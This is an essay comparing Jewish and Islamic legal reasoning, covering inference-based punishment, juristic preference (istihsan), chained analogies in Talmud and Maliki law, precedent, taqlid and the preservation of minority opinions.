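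Later commentators gave two reasons for the rule. One is that the inference might have a refutation that nobody has found yet, and an execution cannot be undone. The other is that the punishment for the lighter offence might not be enough to atone for the graver one. The second reason is almost the same as the Hanafi argument about murder. In both, what suits the lesser wrong need not suit the greater, contrary to the usual assumption in a fortiori arguments about penalties.

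Not every sage accepted the rule against punishment by inference. In Sanhedrin 74a, Rabbi Shimon ben Yochai, a second-century sage, argues by *kal va-chomer* that bystanders may kill a person to stop him from worshipping an idol, as they may to stop a rapist. The Gemara explains that he allowed punishment by inference. It was also uncertain whether the rule covered compensation. The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, applies it to such payments, explaining that the Torah mentions digging a pit as well as opening one because liability for digging could not rest on inference. Yet in Bava Kamma, the owner of the fallen knife is held liable by inference from a common feature. Compensation is easier to reverse than a flogging or an execution, so it calls for less caution.

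Another restriction applies to a type of argument rather than a subject. A *gezerah shavah*, which links two passages through a shared word, needs a received tradition. The Jerusalem Talmud (Pesachim 6:1) illustrates what could happen without one. The laws of impurity mention garments and skins for both dead creeping animals and human corpses. Someone might link the two passages and decide that a dead lizard, like a corpse, makes everything under the same roof impure. He might also decide that a lentil-sized piece of a corpse conveys impurity, as a piece of a lizard that size does, although the law requires an olive-sized piece. The shared words alone do not indicate which rules should carry over, or in which direction.

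### A rich widow's garment

Rabbis also disagreed about whether to follow a rule when its reason does not apply. Deuteronomy 24:17 forbids a creditor to take a widow's garment in pledge. In Bava Metzia 115a, Rabbi Judah applies this to every widow, while Rabbi Shimon limits it to poor widows.

Rabbi Shimon's argument depends on another law, which requires a creditor who takes a poor person's garment as a pledge to return it every night, because the debtor needs it to sleep in. If the debtor is a widow, the creditor's daily visits will give her a bad name among her neighbours. A rich widow has other clothes, so the creditor keeps the pledge until she pays and has no reason to visit.

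Rabbi Judah refused to act on this reason because the verse does not state it, though he did not deny that it might be correct. The Gemara objects that the two men seem to reverse their positions when they read Deuteronomy 17:17, which says that a king must not have many wives, "that his heart turn not away". Rabbi Judah lets the king have as many wives as he likes, provided they do not lead him astray. Rabbi Shimon forbids him to have many wives even if they are all virtuous, and forbids him even one who would lead him astray.

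The Gemara shows that each man is consistent. Rabbi Judah follows the reason for the law about the king because the verse states it. Rabbi Shimon would have worked out that reason for himself, so he takes the extra words to add a ban on even one wife who would lead the king astray.

Rabbi Shimon relies on a reason he has inferred, and Rabbi Judah only on one that the text states. Ibn Hazm would not apply even a stated reason beyond its own case. But the two rabbis use the reason to narrow a rule, while qiyas usually widens one. Narrowing is arguably bolder, because it permits something that the words of the text forbid.

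Later law followed Rabbi Judah. Maimonides (1138–1204), whose code covers the whole of Jewish law, forbids creditors to take a pledge from any widow. As with the Muslim traveller's fast, people can apply the rule without investigating anyone's circumstances.

In the Talmud, Rabbi Isaac explains that the Torah usually omits the reasons for its laws because it gave them for two laws about kings, and Solomon, the wisest of men, broke both (Sanhedrin 21b). One law forbids a king to take many wives, lest they turn his heart away. Solomon took many, confident that this would not happen to him, but in his old age it did. People who know the reason for a rule are often the ones it is meant to restrain, and they are poor judges of whether they need it.

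### Juristic preference

The Hanafis sometimes abandoned an analogy that seemed correct. They called this *istihsan*, literally "considering something good", which modern writers usually translate as juristic preference. Shaleh (1995), in *Ibn Taymiyya's Concept of Istihsan*, traces the practice back to the Prophet's Companions, especially the caliph Umar. The judge Iyas ibn Mu'awiya (d. 740), an early user of the term, advised judges to use qiyas as long as it benefited people, and to follow their preference when qiyas led to bad results.

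The standard example concerns water left in a vessel after a bird of prey has drunk from it. The obvious analogy is with beasts of prey such as wolves. People may not eat the flesh of either kind of animal, and water that a wolf has drunk from is impure, so by analogy the bird's water should be impure too.

The less obvious analogy depends on how the animals drink. A wolf laps water with a tongue covered in saliva, which comes from its impure flesh. A bird takes up water with its beak, which is dry bone, and the bones of a dead animal count as pure. If a dead animal's bone does not make water impure, a living bird's beak should not either. The Hanafis therefore allowed people to use the water, though they discouraged it because such birds feed on carrion.

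Al-Sarakhsi considered the second analogy stronger, though harder to see, because it identifies what actually makes the water impure. Unlawful flesh matters only if something from it gets into the water. He did not regard the bird as an exception to a valid cause. This fits his position in the dispute over trading fresh dates for dried ones, where he held that a true cause has no exceptions.

In other cases the Hanafis set an analogy aside because of different evidence:

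- **A text.** By analogy, nobody can sell goods that do not exist yet. A hadith nevertheless permits *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods such as grain that the seller will deliver later.
- **Consensus.** The same analogy would prevent a customer from ordering shoes from a shoemaker. Jurists allowed it because people had always done so and no one had objected.
- **Necessity.** Strictly speaking, nobody could ever purify a polluted well, since the new water touches the polluted sides. The Hanafis accepted that drawing out the water makes the well clean, because people could not live without wells.

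According to al-Sarakhsi, jurists may extend a ruling based on preference (istihsan) to similar cases if it rests on a hidden analogy, but not if it rests on a text, consensus or necessity. A ruling based on a hidden analogy has a cause that may occur in other cases, while the other kinds are exceptions to the general rule.

Al-Shafi'i rejected istihsan completely. He asked why anyone should obey a scholar who sets aside the sources because he prefers another ruling. He argued that each judge and mufti (a jurist who answers legal questions) would follow his own preference, and the law would differ from city to city. An intelligent person with no legal training could rule by preference equally well. He called istihsan a way of doing what one finds agreeable, and later writers attributed to him the saying that whoever uses it has made himself a lawgiver.

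Al-Bazdawi (d. 1089) and al-Sarakhsi answered that istihsan means choosing the stronger of two pieces of evidence, so personal taste has nothing to do with it. This is a good defence of the ruling on birds. It is less convincing for the early Hanafis, who often wrote only that analogy would give one ruling but they preferred another. Shaleh cites the legal historian Wael Hallaq, who thinks that many of these rulings did rest on personal opinion. Al-Sarakhsi's account seems to describe how his school came to justify istihsan better than how it began. (Al-Shafi'i also wrote "I prefer" now and then, for example when he suggested that a man give thirty dirhams to a wife he has divorced.)

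One of Abu Hanifa's rulings was especially hard to defend. Four witnesses testify that a couple committed adultery in one room, but each names a different corner. By analogy there should be no punishment, because no four witnesses agree on a single act. Abu Hanifa preferred to punish the couple, since they might have moved around the room. Al-Ghazali thought that such a punishment needed much clearer proof. The ruling is also awkward for his school, which barred analogy from the fixed punishments because of doubt.

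Later Shafi'is no longer objected to the Hanafi definition of istihsan (juristic preference) as such. Al-Ghazali accepted istihsan when a text supports it, but asked why anyone would then call it preference instead of following the text. Al-Amidi agreed that nobody could reject a ruling with proper evidence behind it, whatever it was called. By then the disagreement was mostly about whether particular rulings had such evidence.

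Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), a Hanbali, thought that a valid analogy could never conflict with a text. He proposed a stricter test, under which a jurist who treats two similar cases differently must identify a difference between them that the Lawgiver recognises as relevant, and restrict the cause accordingly. A distinction based on a bird's dry beak passes if the law elsewhere treats bone as pure. One based on the corners of a room passes only if the law elsewhere lets witnesses disagree about where the act took place.

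## Whether one analogy may rest on another

Al-Sarakhsi's rule on juristic preference let jurists extend a ruling that already came from a hidden analogy. Scholars in both traditions discussed whether a ruling carried by analogy from case A to case B could then be carried from B to a third case, C. Most Muslim jurists thought it could not. The rabbis generally allowed it but restricted it in the law of sacrifices, and the Talmud works through those restrictions one rule of inference at a time.

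### The majority's dilemma

Most Muslim jurists accepted a base case only if its ruling rested on the Qur'an, the Sunna or consensus. An Algerian university handout, *أقيسة الأئمة هل يقاس عليها* ("May One Draw Analogies from the Imams' Analogies?"), illustrates their argument with the hadith on unequal exchange. Suppose a jurist has extended the rule from wheat to rice and now wants to extend it from rice to oil. He has to rely on some feature that oil shares with rice, and there are three possibilities:

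1. It is the feature that linked rice to wheat, such as being a food that keeps. He should then compare oil with wheat directly, because going through rice only makes the argument longer.
2. It is a different feature, but wheat has it too. He is still really comparing oil with wheat, and is proposing a second cause for the same ruling.
3. It is a different feature that wheat lacks. The ruling on wheat then gives no support, and the analogy fails.

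The third possibility is the dangerous one. The jurist might compare water lilies with rice because both grow in water. But rice has its ruling only because of what it shares with wheat, which does not grow in water, and nothing in the hadith suggests that growing in water matters to a sale.

The argument is hard to answer when the jurist claims to know the cause. The middle case may still be useful in practice, since a jurist who has already thought about rice may find it easier to see what matters about wheat. But rice then only helps him find his argument and is not part of the proof.

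### The jurists who allowed chains

The Malikis, some Shafi'is and Hanbalis, and the Hanafi scholar Abu Abd Allah al-Basri disagreed with the majority and allowed chains of analogies. Al-Shirazi also allowed them at first but later changed his mind.

Ibn Rushd al-Jadd (d. 1126), a judge in Cordoba and the grandfather ("al-jadd") of the philosopher Averroes, defended resting one analogy on another. According to Safran's *Revisiting al-ʿUtbī's Mustakhraja* (2026), Ibn Rushd wanted to reform Maliki jurisprudence and strengthen the school's authority. The jurists of his time still relied on the collected opinions of Malik and his students, so they often had to reason from rulings that had themselves been reached by reasoning.

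The Malikis argued that a new case is "new" only while its ruling is uncertain. Once jurists know the ruling, the case becomes a base in its own right, and they may look for another cause in it. This argument assumes the point in dispute. The majority objected that a derived ruling's only support is the cause it was derived from, and calling the case a base does not add any support.

They also appealed to practice. Ibn Rushd wrote that Malik and his followers all reasoned this way, and a later Maliki, Ibn Marzuq, found many examples in the *Mudawwana*, an early collection of the school's law. The handout replies that more jurists avoided the practice than followed it. Ibn Marzuq's better argument was that a jurist who follows an imam (here, the founder of a school) treats the imam's words as the imam treated the words of revelation, so Malik's ruling has its own authority for that jurist,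 however Malik reached it.

Ibn Rushd compared law with the rational sciences, which draw conclusions from self-evident truths and then further conclusions from those, without limit. He thought jurists could likewise base rulings on the Qur'an, the Sunna and consensus, and further rulings on those, as long as each step went from one case to the case closest to it.

The comparison with geometry leaves out the uncertainty of each analogy. A theorem is as certain after a hundred valid steps as after one, but an analogy from an inferred cause is only probable, so a chain of them becomes less certain with each step. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being sound, a chain of three has about a 73% chance of being sound throughout, and a chain of ten about 35%.

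Ibn Rushd also required that a jurist reason from a derived ruling only when he cannot reason directly from the Qur'an, the Sunna or consensus. The handout favors the majority's position but accepts chains on this condition, so that no case is left without a ruling. Yet the condition does not remove the majority's objection. Since a direct analogy is available whenever a new case shares a cause with one in the texts, the condition allows chains only where there is no shared cause, which is where the majority thought they had no support.

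Muhammad Abu Zahra, a twentieth-century Egyptian scholar, suggested that a chain of analogies might still be well founded if it starts from a settled rule that emerges from many texts together and cannot be traced to any one of them. Such a rule gives the jurist textual support without a single base case. But Abu Zahra declined to endorse chaining as a matter of Islamic law. He compared it to what happens after a modern high court confirms a judge's analogy, when lawyers reason from the decision without going back to the statute.

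### Chains in the law of sacrifices

The Talmud's main discussion is in tractate Zevachim ("Sacrifices"), 49b–51a. Rabbi Yochanan, a third-century sage in Palestine, taught that a ruling reached by inference may be the basis for another inference everywhere in the Torah except in consecrated matters, meaning sacrifices and the Temple. According to Sefaria's notes on the passage, nobody questioned the practice outside this area.

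In an example from outside sacrificial law, the rabbis rested one analogy on another to decide the status of discoloured garments. Under the law of skin disease, a person whose whole body has turned white is pure. The rabbis extended this rule from the body to the head by *hekkesh*, an inference from two subjects that the text places side by side, since one verse mentions both head and feet. They then extended it from the head to garments by *gezerah shavah*, an inference from a shared word, so a garment that is discoloured all over is also pure.

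Rabbi Yochanan would not have allowed the same two steps for a sacrifice. The restriction comes from the rule that certain offerings must be slaughtered on the north side of the Temple courtyard. The Torah says this of the burnt offering, and the sin offering follows by hekkesh because it must be slaughtered "in the place of the burnt offering". Leviticus 14:13 then compares a third sacrifice, the guilt offering of a person recovering from skin disease, with both of the others. According to Hadran's *Zevachim 49*, the Babylonian sage Ravina explains in the Gemara why the verse needed both. He reasoned that the comparison with the sin offering would have been enough if one hekkesh could follow another, and concluded that the verse includes the burnt offering to show that it cannot.

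Ravina's colleague Mar Zutra asked him why the verse did not mention the burnt offering alone, which would also avoid a chain. Ravina answered that readers might then think the Torah allowed chains and had merely preferred to cite the primary case. His reasoning depends on the rabbis' usual assumption that no word of the Torah is superfluous.

The Gemara then asks whether one inference may rest on another for every pairing of four rules: hekkesh, gezerah shavah, *kal va-chomer* (the a fortiori inference) and *binyan av* (the inference from a model case). The table gives the results, which come mostly from the discussion in Hadran's *Zevachim 50* and apply only to consecrated matters.

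| How the first ruling was derived | Then hekkesh | Then gezerah shavah | Then kal va-chomer | Then binyan av |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hekkesh | Barred | Barred | Permitted | Unresolved |
| Gezerah shavah | Disputed | Permitted | Permitted | Unresolved |
| Kal va-chomer | Disputed | Permitted | Permitted | Unresolved |
| Binyan av | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The two disputed entries depend on an example from Rav Papa. The rabbis inferred by gezerah shavah that a person may buy a peace offering with money from the second tithe, and by hekkesh that the same is true of a thanks offering. Mar Zutra objected that tithed grain is not consecrated, so the example did not count. Ravina thought the example counted because the rulings it led to concerned sacrifices.

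Both barred combinations use only wording or placement. Kal va-chomer, by contrast, compares the content of the cases, and it can build on any result except possibly that of a binyan av. Binyan av is the closest of the four to qiyas, and the Gemara leaves every question about it open. Rabbi Yirmeya tried to show that a binyan av could not build on the result of a hekkesh, arguing that the Torah would otherwise not have needed to mention the north side for the guilt offering. The Gemara answered that the inference from the sin offering to the guilt offering would fail anyway, because a sin offering atones for graver sins.

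One of the permitted chains also shows how a middle case can affect the result. The Torah requires people to skin a burnt offering and cut it into pieces before burning it. By gezerah shavah, they must also cut up the High Priest's bull, but another phrase in the Torah indicates that they leave its skin on. A second gezerah shavah extends the rule of cutting up without skinning to the offerings of the Day of Atonement. Someone reasoning directly from the burnt offering might have concluded that these offerings should be skinned too. The majority's dilemma does not apply to this chain, because the middle case has its own text and the links depend on shared words, not a shared cause.

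### A rule that settles its own scope

For several of these pairings, the Gemara cites no example and decides by kal va-chomer instead, including whether one kal va-chomer may rest on another. Franks examines this unusual procedure in *The Realm of the Sacred, wherein We may not Draw an Inference*.

The first such argument concerns whether a ruling from a gezerah shavah can support a kal va-chomer. A ruling from a hekkesh can support a kal va-chomer even though it cannot support another hekkesh. According to Rav Papa, a ruling from a gezerah shavah can support a hekkesh, so it should surely support a kal va-chomer as well. For those who rejected Rav Papa's example, the Gemara relies instead on the fact that a ruling from one gezerah shavah can support another gezerah shavah.

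To argue in this way, the sages had to rank the rules of inference themselves. Franks finds that they did so in three ways:

- **By output:** one rule is stronger than another if its results can support an inference that the other's results cannot.
- **By input:** one rule is stronger if it can start from results that the other cannot use.
- **By repetition:** a rule that can follow itself is stronger than one that cannot.

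Ranking by input is the least obvious, because the sages used it to draw conclusions about output. Franks points out that the ability to give and the ability to receive do not always go together. For instance, people with type O-negative blood can give red cells to almost anyone but can receive them only from other O-negative donors.

Three standards of strength might also conflict, and the sages could then have proved almost anything by choosing whichever one suited them. Franks therefore restates the standards in formal logic and proves that ranking by repetition follows from ranking by input, and that a consistent system can satisfy all three. He concludes that the sages had a single idea of strength in mind. His proof shows that their arguments are compatible, but it is weaker evidence of what they were thinking, because there are so few arguments that the sages might have avoided conflict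 without any such idea.

He also goes a little beyond the Talmud in listing both disputed combinations as barred for Mar Zutra. The Gemara leaves open, for anyone who rejects Rav Papa's example, whether a hekkesh may follow a kal va-chomer. The difference may be small in practice, because Franks reads Rabbi Yochanan as requiring separate proof for every combination, so an unproven one would be as unusable as a forbidden one.

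The most intricate argument is the Gemara's first attempt to show that one kal va-chomer may follow another:

1. Gezerah shavah cannot start from the result of a hekkesh, yet its own results can support a kal va-chomer.
2. Kal va-chomer can start from the result of a hekkesh, so it is the stronger rule.
3. Its results should therefore support a kal va-chomer too.

The Gemara rejects this proof that one kal va-chomer may support another, calling it the "grandson" of a kal va-chomer. The sages had just proved, by kal va-chomer, that the results of a gezerah shavah can support a kal va-chomer. The Tosafot, medieval commentators on the Talmud, objected that the argument is circular, since it already uses one kal va-chomer to support another. Rashi (1040–1105), the best-known commentator, reasoned that anyone who relied on the proof in a real case would be stacking three such inferences, while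 the proof supports at most two. The Tosafot replied that if a rule may be applied to its own result once, it should be possible to do so any number of times.

The Gemara then offers a second argument, using hekkesh instead of gezerah shavah. A teaching from the school of Rabbi Ishmael had established that the result of a hekkesh can support a kal va-chomer, so the new proof uses only one kal va-chomer. But someone who relies on it in a real case still uses one kal va-chomer to permit another, so the Gemara calls it the "son" of a kal va-chomer.

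Both commentators assume that every argument using a rule has a hidden premise, that the rule may be applied. Franks compares this to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise refuses to accept any conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that licenses it, then demands a rule for using that rule. The regress goes on forever in Carroll's story but stops after one generation in the Gemara.

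The *Birkat ha-Zevach*, a seventeenth-century commentary, asks why the sages needed to settle the matter. If B is graver than A and C is graver than B, then C is graver than A, and a jurist can argue directly from A to C. The middle case is then superfluous, as in the first part of the Muslim majority's dilemma. Franks answers that the shortcut works only when both steps rank the same sort of thing, so it cannot remove a step about the rules of inference from an argument about sacrifices.

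### How a chain drifts

The Gemara's last questions, about rulings from a binyan av, lead to a series of comparisons about offerings left too long. In Franks's translation, blood that has passed its proper time may stay on the altar because sacrificial portions that have passed theirs may stay, and those portions may stay because meat in the same condition is still fit. The Gemara objects that a case where something is done properly cannot show what happens when it is done improperly. It explains that the ruling rests on a verse and that the comparisons only clarify it.

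An invented chain of analogies shows how such a difference can go unnoticed. It begins with the hadith that forbids a judge to decide a case while angry. The cause of the prohibition is that his mind is disturbed.

| Judge | What he shares with the previous judge | Is his mind disturbed? |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | (base case) | Yes |
| Severely hungry after two days without food | A disturbed mind | Yes |
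| Fasting, late in the afternoon | Many hours without food | Slightly, if at all |
| Skipped breakfast and is not hungry | No food yet today | No |

Each judge closely resembles the one before, yet the jurist ends by telling a calm, clear-headed man to postpone a hearing because he missed breakfast. The jurist goes wrong at the second link, where he replaces the disturbed mind with going without food as the basis for the analogy. The hungry judge has that feature but the angry one does not, so the argument falls under the third part of the dilemma.

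A chain of analogies can also go wrong when the cause stays the same but weakens at each step. A jurist might extend the ban on hearing cases from a furious judge to an annoyed one, then to a mildly irritated one. Some jurists allowed a slightly angry judge to hear a case, so the chain has to stop somewhere, but no single step shows where it should stop.

Ibn Rushd's rule of moving only to the nearest case does not prevent either problem, because it limits the length of each step but not the total distance. His other condition, that the jurist must first try to reason from the texts, works better. Compared directly with the angry judge, the man who missed breakfast plainly lacks the cause. But a later jurist can make that comparison only if he knows that the ruling on the fasting judge was derived, and from which text. If a book of law lists all four rulings without their sources, he could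 easily mistake the third for a settled base case and continue from there.

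## The force of earlier decisions and the record of dissent

Under common-law precedent, an earlier decision in a similar case may bind a judge. Rabbis and Muslim jurists usually treated such a decision as evidence of the law, and a qualified scholar could reject it if he had good reasons. They therefore had to make the law predictable in other ways, and both kept records of the opinions that lost.

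### Learning law from a decided case

The rabbis often cite a *ma'aseh*, an act or a decided case, to prove a point of law. Mishnah Sukkah 2:7 shows how uncertain such proof can be. During the festival of Sukkot, Jews eat in a temporary hut. The House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, two rival schools of the first century, disagreed over whether a man may sit in the hut with his table inside the house. The House of Hillel recalled that elders of both schools had once found a sage sitting this way and said nothing. According to the House of Shammai, the elders had told him that if he always sat that way, he had never kept the commandment.

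In Sefaria's *Bava Batra 130b*, two sages agree that Rabbi Judah the Prince let a father leave his estate to whichever of his heirs he chose. One reports that Rabbi Judah stated this as the law, and the other reports that he ruled this way in an actual case. The Gemara explains that they disagreed about which kind of report is the better source.

Under an older teaching on the same page, a student may not learn the law from study alone or from an act alone until his teachers tell him that it is law for practice (*halakha le-ma'aseh*). OU Torah's *Bava Basra* explains that a sage who is studying may only be saying which view seems more reasonable, and that someone who watches a decision may not know all the facts. Yom Tov of Seville (d. around 1330), a Spanish commentator known as the Ritva, adds that the decision may have been a one-time measure.

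The student may act on a ruling once his teachers have given it to him for practice, "provided that he does not compare" it with other cases. The Gemara objects that rabbis compare cases throughout the Torah. Rav Ashi therefore limits the warning to *tereifot*, animals with fatal injuries, which Jews may not eat. An animal may die if an organ is cut on one side but live if it is cut on the other, so a resemblance between two wounds is weak evidence that the same ruling applies.

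Rava told two of his students that if they found a refutation of one of his rulings while he was alive, they should bring it to him, and he would either explain the ruling or withdraw it. After his death, they should not tear up the ruling, because he might have had an answer. But they should not follow it either, because a judge "has only what his eyes see".

### Later authorities and responsa

Menachem Elon (1923–2013), an Israeli Supreme Court judge and historian of Jewish law, explained why rabbis take earlier decisions seriously. In a passage quoted in *Medical frontiers in Jewish law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, he traces an authority's judgments and conduct to that person's deep knowledge of halakha and ability to tell similar cases from different ones. This is a reason to trust an expert, but a better argument from another expert outweighs it.

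In Elon's account, binding precedent also conflicts with the principle that the law follows the later authorities (*hilkheta ke-vatra'ei*). The usual justification is that later scholars knew the earlier views and took them into account. Moses Isserles (d. 1572), a Polish authority, therefore held that a judge need not follow later scholars who ruled without knowing of an early opinion that has since come to light, because they might have changed their minds had they known of it.

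Asher ben Yehiel applied similar reasoning to a judge who contradicts the *geonim*, the heads of the Babylonian academies after the Talmud. If the judge did not know their view and accepts it when he hears it, he made a mistake and must reverse his decision. If he knows their view and still disagrees, he may rule against them, provided that the Talmud does not settle the matter and his proofs convince his contemporaries.

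Maimonides gave laws that courts inferred from the Torah less protection than decrees they enacted. In his view, a later high court that finds an earlier court's inference unconvincing may overturn the resulting law, even if the later court is less distinguished. To repeal a decree, it generally has to be greater than the earlier court in wisdom and number.

Most post-Talmudic case law is in the *responsa*, rabbis' written answers to questions from individuals, communities and other judges. Elon estimated that about 300,000 survive. Jacob Moellin (d. 1427), a German rabbi, thought responsa were a better guide than the codes because their authors were ruling for practice, as the teaching in Bava Batra requires. But not every responsum began with a real question. Later scholars believed that Israel Isserlein (d. 1460) had made up the questions in his best-known collection.

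### Umar's two rulings on one inheritance problem

The caliph Umar decided the same inheritance problem in opposite ways. A childless woman dies, leaving her husband, her mother, two or more maternal half-brothers and one or more full brothers. Under the Qur'an's rules, her husband gets half, her mother a sixth, and the half-brothers a third between them. Full brothers take whatever is left, which here is nothing.

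In HadithWeb's *Sunan al-Darimi 668*, al-Hakam ibn Mas'ud reports that Umar at first refused to let the full brothers share in the inheritance. A year later he allowed it. When his visitors reminded him of what he had said before, he replied that the first decision stood as he had made it then, and the second as he made it now. (The English translation there refers to foster brothers, but the Arabic in Tohed's *Hadith 668* names the case *al-musharraka*, "the shared estate".)

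The table applies both rulings to an estate of 60 dinars, with two half-brothers and two full brothers.

| Heir | First ruling | Second ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 30 | 30 |
| Mother | 10 | 10 |
| Each maternal half-brother | 10 | 5 |
| Each full brother | 0 | 5 |

In some versions of the story, the full brothers persuade Umar by telling him to suppose that their father was a donkey, since they would still have the same mother as the half-brothers. In the terms of qiyas, they claim that the cause of the half-brothers' share is descent from the dead woman's mother, and that also sharing her father cannot count against the full brothers. The other side can answer that the Qur'an puts full brothers under a different rule, which sometimes leaves them with nothing. The Malikis and Shafi'is adopted Umar's second ruling, and the Hanafis and Hanbalis his first.

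Jurists cited the story in support of the maxim that one exercise of legal reasoning does not annul another (*al-ijtihad la yunqad bi-mithlihi*). Al-Ghazali argued that if a new opinion could undo an old judgment, a third opinion could undo the second, and nobody could rely on any judgment. The maxim makes a decided case final for the people involved but does not make it a precedent, since Umar's first ruling did not bind Umar himself.

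The letter attributed to Umar that defenders of qiyas cited also tells a judge not to let yesterday's decision keep him from returning to the truth. The two texts are compatible if the letter is about how the judge should decide the next case.

The maxim protects only judgments that are open to reasonable disagreement. In his handbook of Maliki law, the Egyptian jurist Khalil ibn Ishaq (d. around 1365) lets another judge overturn a decision that contradicts a decisive text or an a fortiori analogy. He also lets judges reverse their own decisions if they later find a better rule, which is hard to reconcile with al-Ghazali's argument. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 33a) likewise distinguishes a mistake about settled law, which a judge must correct, from choosing the wrong side of an open dispute, where his decision may stand.

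### How following a school made the law predictable

If judges are free to disagree with earlier judgments, people need some other way to know what the law will be. In Islamic law, that predictability came from *taqlid*, which means following an earlier jurist's doctrine instead of using independent reasoning (*ijtihad*) to work it out again from the sources. According to Islamic Law Blog's *Scholarship in Plain English* (2017), taqlid became the dominant method after Sunnis recognised four schools of law in the late eleventh century.

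Many historians have described the centuries of taqlid as a decline. The Moroccan scholar al-Hajawi compared them to old age and senility. In *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity*, Fadel (2023) argues instead that taqlid met a need for stable rules, much as the rule of law does in modern states.

Fadel illustrates the problem with an example from al-Ghazali. A man marries a woman because a jurist has told him the marriage is valid. If the jurist later changes his mind, the man has to divorce her, unless a judge has already upheld the marriage. Fadel concludes that people could rely only on the opinions of dead jurists, who could no longer change their minds. Rava drew the opposite conclusion from a judge's death, since the judge can no longer defend his ruling against an objection.

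But dead jurists had also contradicted themselves. More than a hundred students transmitted Malik's opinions, and their reports often conflicted. Ibn al-Qasim (d. 806) said that he and his fellow student Ashhab might as well have studied under two different teachers. Some later jurists therefore allowed a judge or mufti to choose among a school's opinions, a doctrine called *takhyir*.

Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), a Shafi'i, told of several respected Maliki jurists who issued opinions that harmed a man's interests while he was away. When he came back and asked them why, they said they had not known the case was his, and gave him the opposite opinion. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285), a Maliki in Cairo, warned muftis against giving the strict rule to ordinary people and the lenient one to rulers. Fadel finds that later jurists rejected takhyir because nobody could check whether a judge had chosen honestly.

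The Malikis solved the problem in three steps:

1. **Choosing one opinion.** They gave priority to Malik's last view on each question, and presumed that Ibn al-Qasim had reported it correctly in the *Mudawwana*. They called the resulting rule the *mashhur*, the school's established opinion.
2. **Writing it down.** In the thirteenth century, Ibn al-Hajib wrote a *mukhtasar* (abridgement) that labelled the school's opinions by their standing. In the next century, Khalil wrote one that usually gave only the established rule.
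3. **Limiting judges.** A judge without advanced training had to apply that rule. Al-Bunani (d. 1780) held that his judgment was otherwise void, and cited an earlier jurist's report that such judgments had in fact been overturned.

Al-Qarafi was even stricter with junior jurists. He did not let them apply a general rule from an introductory book to a case the book did not mention, because a more advanced book might contain an exception.

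Fadel calls the result a "codified common law". Its authority lay in the school's handbook rather than in past judgments, so a litigant could learn the likely outcome without knowing any earlier rulings. Fadel's evidence comes mainly from jurists' accounts of what judges should do, so it shows less about how often judges complied. Even the theory left gaps, and Khalil marked questions on which he could find no settled rule. Two of his Egyptian commentators held that if a judge departed from the established rule, only he could correct the ruling, unless the terms of his appointment bound him to that rule.

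Predictability also depended on which school the judge belonged to. From 1265, Cairo had a chief judge for each of the four schools, so a litigant could sometimes look for the school whose rule suited him.

New cases entered the handbooks largely through *fatwas*, muftis' answers to questions, which are not binding, unlike a judge's decision. The historian Wael Hallaq has shown how later authors removed the names and incidental details from important fatwas and added the rulings to works on the law. Removing details makes a fatwa easier to reuse but can remove a fact that mattered to the ruling. Al-Qarafi warned that a ruling based on local custom must change when the custom does, so a mufti who copies it from an old book may mislead the people who consult him.

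### Why rejected opinions stay in the record

Although the law follows the majority, the Mishnah records many minority opinions. Mishnah Eduyot 1:5 explains that a later court may approve of an individual's view and rely on it. It adds that a court cannot annul another court's decision unless it exceeds the other in wisdom and number.

Commentators disagreed about how these two statements fit together. Samson of Sens, a French scholar of around 1200, wrote that if most sages of a later generation accept the individual's reasons, the law will follow him. On this reading, a recorded dissent keeps a question open, and a later court can adopt the dissent without being greater than the first court. The passage can also mean that the later court must still be greater, and that the dissent only gives that court an earlier opinion to rely on.

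In the next paragraph, Rabbi Judah gives almost the opposite reason for recording minority views. If someone claims to have received a tradition that contradicts the law, others can tell him that he heard a particular sage's rejected opinion. The Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, also gives both explanations but attributes them differently. There, Rabbi Judah says that people may one day need the minority view.

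One record can serve both purposes, but they require different information. To identify an opinion as rejected, people need to know only who held it and that he lost, while a court considering reviving it also needs his reasons. The Mishnah often omits these reasons, which better fits the purpose of identifying rejected opinions, and the rabbis of the Gemara try to supply them.

The rabbis sometimes relied on a rejected opinion in an emergency. In Berakhot 9a, two scholars get drunk at a wedding and fail to recite the evening Shema before dawn. Rabbi Joshua ben Levi lets them recite it late because Rabbi Shimon had allowed this and "is worthy to rely on" in a time of need.

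Muslim jurists wrote books about *ikhtilaf*, disagreement among scholars. The best known in Europe is *Bidayat al-mujtahid* by Ibn Rushd (Averroes). For each question he sets out the main positions and tries to explain what caused the disagreement, such as an ambiguous word, conflicting hadith or competing analogies. A reader can then see what kind of evidence might settle the disagreement.

Handbooks within the same school treated rejected opinions differently. On Fadel's reading, Ibn al-Hajib included them for advanced jurists, who were allowed to use them. Khalil left most of them out and put his own views on disputed points in a separate commentary. Students could therefore learn the rules from one book without mistaking an author's preference for his school's doctrine.

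Some rejected opinions came back into use. Al-Shafi'i changed many of his views after moving from Iraq to Egypt, and his followers normally treated the later view as replacing the earlier one. But in about twenty cases, jurists of his school preferred the earlier view. Ibn al-Salah argued that, since al-Shafi'i had abandoned these opinions, adopting them was like borrowing from another school.

### One right answer or many

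Muslim theorists also debated whether two qualified jurists who disagree can both be right. Al-Shirazi held that God has one correct ruling for every question, and that a jurist who misses it after an honest search is mistaken but not blameworthy. His side cited a hadith that a judge who reasons to the right answer receives two rewards, and one who reasons to a wrong answer receives one.

Al-Ghazali held that every qualified jurist is right where there is no decisive text. He argued that God has not fixed a ruling for jurists to find in such cases, and that each jurist's duty is to follow what he thinks most probable. He took the hadith to be about a judge who fails to find something that does exist, such as the true owner of disputed property.

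Al-Shirazi's side objected that the same thing cannot be both lawful and unlawful. Al-Ghazali replied that it can be lawful for one person and unlawful for another, as carrion is lawful only for the starving. This removes the contradiction, but leaves it unclear what a jurist is looking for if there is no answer until he has formed an opinion. Some who agreed that every jurist is right said that the jurist looks for the ruling God would have given if He had given one, which comes close to admitting that there is a best answer.

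Fadel points out that the debate made little difference in practice. Even those who believed in one correct answer agreed that nobody could know for certain which disputed opinion it was, so they treated all qualified opinions as equally likely to be correct. Uncertainty does not by itself make the opinions equally likely, because one can have better evidence than another without being certain.

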